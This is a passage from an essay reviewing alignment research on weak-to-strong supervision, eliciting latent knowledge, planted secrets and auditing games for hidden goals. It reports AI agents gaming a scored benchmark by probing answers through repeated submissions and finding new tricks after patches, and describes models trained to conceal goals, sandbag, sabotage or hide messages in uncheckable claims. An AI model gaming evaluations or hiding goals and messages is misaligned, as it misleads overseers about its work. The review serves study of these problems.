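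The critics' case is strongest against a developer that treats good behaviour by one model as proof about a much more capable one. It is weaker if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and researchers keep some of their tests out of training. Both conditions are matters of degree, and competition between companies makes the first hard to meet. Anthropic's own report contains both sides of the dispute. The company argues against hidden misalignment partly on the grounds that earlier Claude models did not seem to have it, but also lists as a limitation the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

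## Two series of alignment experiments: supervising stronger models and finding hidden goals

OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on two skills that people can practise on today's models. One is training a model to do a task well when its teachers can't reliably judge its answers. The other is finding knowledge or goals that a model doesn't reveal. Researchers have tried easier and harder versions of both, so we can check whether success on the easier ones carried over to the harder ones.

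### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody can yet experiment on a model much smarter than people, so researchers at OpenAI put a weaker model in the place of the people. For each task, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This weak teacher then labelled a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
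2. They trained a large model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained the same large model separately on correct answers, to find the best it could do. This is the ceiling.

The score, called performance gap recovered, is

(taught − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, so the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite the teacher's mistakes.

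One might expect the student simply to copy the mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model already knows a lot about the task from its general training, so the teacher only has to show it which task is meant. How far this worked depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | An addition that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap) |
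| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to over 40%, and less for larger students | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings (roughly 10 to 20 points more) |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. The method did worst on this task, so someone who had seen only the language results would have been far too optimistic about it. None of the additions worked on all three tasks.

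When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training the student for too long. Its bounds on the student's errors depend mainly on how good the teacher is and on the training objective.

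### Small steps between models

The chess result matters for plans to align AI in stages. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one such plan, in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next. The hope is that the current generation can do the necessary research if the next is only slightly more capable.

In the earlier example, suppose there is also a medium-sized model with a ceiling of 70%, and a student always recovers 60% of the gap. The medium model reaches 66% and then teaches the large model, which reaches 74.4% instead of 72%. This calculation assumes the medium model teaches as well as any other model that scores 66%, even though it has picked up some of its own teacher's mistakes.

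Burns and colleagues tried this with two intermediate models. It clearly helped in chess, especially for the larger students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling. Image recognition looks more like chess, since *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher got weaker relative to the student. Small steps therefore seem to help where the problem is a wide gap between teacher and student, but reward modelling went badly even when that gap was fairly small.

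Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their test may be easier than the real problem. First, large models are not especially good at imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, including when the judge is wrong. Second, the models' general training data contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and it may be harder to draw out an ability that no human has shown.

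### From 0.23 to 0.97

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a much higher score on a task close to reward modelling, again predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

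The agents could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some extracted answers by changing the prediction for one question and checking whether the score rose. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next. On a coding task, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the test, the agents found new ones, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

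The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method works on fresh data. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that the agents had in effect been tuning their methods on the test, and checked two of the ideas on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Both ideas worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on code. The other failed on code because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

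They also used Anthropic's production system to train the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with an idea that had scored 0.78. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences badly and that the idea itself may be sound. They may be right, but this was a single trial, and it didn't test the idea that had scored 0.97.

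The gap in size was also modest. The student had 4 billion parameters, eight times as many as the teacher's 0.5 billion, whereas the largest model in the 2023 experiments had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. A near-perfect score across the smaller gap is therefore weak evidence about performance across the larger one.

Gains on a different set of problems held up better. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported on agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, one at a time. The best methods still worked on new kinds of test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, though each person had at most eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing results.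 This is good evidence that this sort of work can be automated, but it is limited to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers could already recognise and score.

### The diamond in the vault

A student that copies its teacher's mistakes is also the main worry in the other line of research. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, illustrated this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there, and they train it by checking its answers against footage from a camera that a thief might tamper with.

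Training could then produce a system that reports what has happened to the diamond, or one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when someone fools the camera, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them. Getting a model to give the first kind of answer is called eliciting latent knowledge. This goal is narrower than alignment as a whole because it covers only simple questions with clear answers that the model already knows.

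In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would work even in the worst case. Nobody could test this, so the judges looked for counterexamples, meaning descriptions of a possible AI and world in which the method would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples the center already had. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if a new counterexample was needed to break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal the center hadn't considered, if it looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

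The contest attracted 197 proposals, none of which won $50,000. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

The judges graded each proposal by how pessimistic their assumptions had to be to break it. For example, many entrants suggested rewarding the AI's answers when a second AI found them useful, since true answers carry useful information. The simplest version earned only an honourable mention, because the first AI could secretly pass on information through its choice of words. Better versions limited the wording and required the answers to be consistent. To break those, the judges had to assume that the AI could hide a message in its claims about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. They considered this a substantial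 extra assumption, so they awarded those versions prizes.

This is a clever way to pay for partial progress on a problem that nobody can test, and it rewards work that would get no credit under the Clay Institute's rules. Its weakness is that a proposal can win because the judges haven't thought hard enough. The center admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also found that most proposals resembled ideas it had already considered. A counterexample shows only that a method could fail, and the center did not claim that such cases would arise in practice.

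Three of the winning entries proposed training an honest reporter for a simple AI, then adapting it to a series of slightly more complex ones. The idea was that, at each step, slightly updating an honest reporter should be easier than switching to one that predicts human beliefs. The judges' counterexample was an AI that develops a completely new way of predicting the world. The new method contributes very little at first, so the AI changes gradually. But an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for that method straight away, and predicting what people would believe may be simpler. This is a more precise version of Nate Soares's worry about a sharp left turn, and it applies however small the steps are.

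### Wrong answers on cue

Experimenters have mostly studied milder cases, in which they know the truth and can check what a tool finds. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a tool that searches a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth, meaning that the probabilities it gives a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. When the researchers showed a model some wrongly answered questions before asking it new ones, the accuracy of its written answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the answers they read from its internal activity were still 83.8% accurate.

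Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high, so they would call 23 + 45 = 78 true.

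The researchers knew every correct answer, the cue and the rule behind the mistakes. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, only on easy questions with Alice's name, then tested them on hard questions with Bob's. A probe succeeded if it could tell true statements from false ones even when the model answered wrongly. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's, measured with much the same formula that Burns and colleagues used.

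The 2022 tool recovered 54%, so it still worked at the harder stage, but less well than an ordinary classifier trained on correct answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%. In the other line of research, one of the Claude agents' ideas, which scored 0.93, used the tool to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. This is a clear case of a method carrying over from one line of research to the other, rather than from an earlier stage to a later one within the same line.

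### Models with a secret

In 2025 researchers began to plant specific secrets in models. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. In one model, the secret word "smile" showed up clearly in the internal activity while the model gave hints.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools for uncovering three kinds of secret: a word, an instruction written in code, and the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the examiner. It was told what kind of secret to look for and succeeded if it guessed the secret. It got one guess at the word, five at the instruction and one at the gender, where a blind guess is right half the time.

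In one of the best tools, the experimenters wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Such tools revealed the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. But when the examiner had to rely on direct questions about the secret word, nearly every tool failed. Asking for the word in another language improved the results, which suggests the model had mainly learned to avoid one English word.

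In an earlier draft of the same paper, tools that read the model's internal activity had appeared to work much better on the secret word. The researchers then realised that they had trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret, which biased the models' activity towards it. When they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, the earlier results turned out to be unrealistically good, because the tools had partly been detecting the effects of the narrow training.

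### Searching without knowing what to find

In an auditing game, examiners have to work out what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a model they had trained to pursue, and conceal, the goal of gaining reward in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams of people investigated without knowing the goal. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

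Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the game tested only one planted goal, and people who know the answer can't replay it. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent had solved the same game in 13% of its attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so either the agents tended to miss the same things or combining their findings lost some correct answers.

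Other games gave mixed results. In the blind game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the examiners mostly succeeded on simple trial models but then classified only one, and later two, of five harder models correctly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes tests of the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both harmless ones. The procedure was more realistic than in the 2025 games, but the saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide.

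Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the single model with 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only in particular situations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

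The investigator was an AI agent that knew there was a planted behaviour but had no list of possibilities. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Withholding the list was essential, because an agent that had it could guess the same ten of the 14 behaviours every time and succeed 71% of the time. The test included no harmless models, so it did not measure false alarms.

Tools that had worked in earlier experiments were only partly useful to the agent. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Letting it write the opening of the model's replies, which had worked well on two of the planted secrets, made no real difference. When a second AI model wrote many varied openings for it, the success rate rose to 51.6%. The agent often used its tools badly, and it left one tool untried in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. It also failed to recognize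 what some of its evidence meant. When it was investigating a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

The method of planting mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read internal activity helped a little on the easiest group, but on models with the stronger training they did worse on average than chat alone. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate, and the best raised it by only 2.1 points. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended several that lower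 the success rate on the hardest.

### Faults that nobody planted

Neither line of research has tested a model that is more capable than all its examiners and has a fault that nobody planted. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments were stronger than their teachers, and the models with secrets were larger than the models examining them, but in every case someone who had the correct answers scored the results.

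Researchers plant faults in models so that they have a known answer to measure progress against. Mallen and colleagues point out that on questions too hard for human experts, there would be no correct answers to use. If an examiner finds nothing in a model with a planted fault, they have missed something. Other researchers can repeat the test with new tools or vary the fault to see which results hold up. Sheshadri and colleagues could learn that their tools' performance depended on the training method only because they had planted the same behaviours in several ways.

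The objection is that planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief training on one behaviour changes a small part of a model in a fairly readable way. A fault that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely. The misleading early results with the secret word are direct evidence that this can happen. But Taylor and colleagues note that the bias could also go the other way, since a model deliberately trained to fool examiners may be harder to catch than one that goes wrong by accident.

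Nobody knows which effect is larger, and this matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the tools never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 33% if the tools find 51.3% of faults, but only to about 44% if they find 22.2%. For a fault that nobody planted, the detection rate could be outside this range.

The weak-to-strong score has a similar problem. Its ceiling comes from training on correct answers, so nobody could calculate the score for a task where people can't supply those answers.

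Ordinary models already have faults that nobody planted, including the one Sheshadri and colleagues started with. They did not remove its existing quirks, and they warn that an agent may report one of those instead of the planted behaviour. The agent would get no credit for this under their scoring, even if the problem was real.
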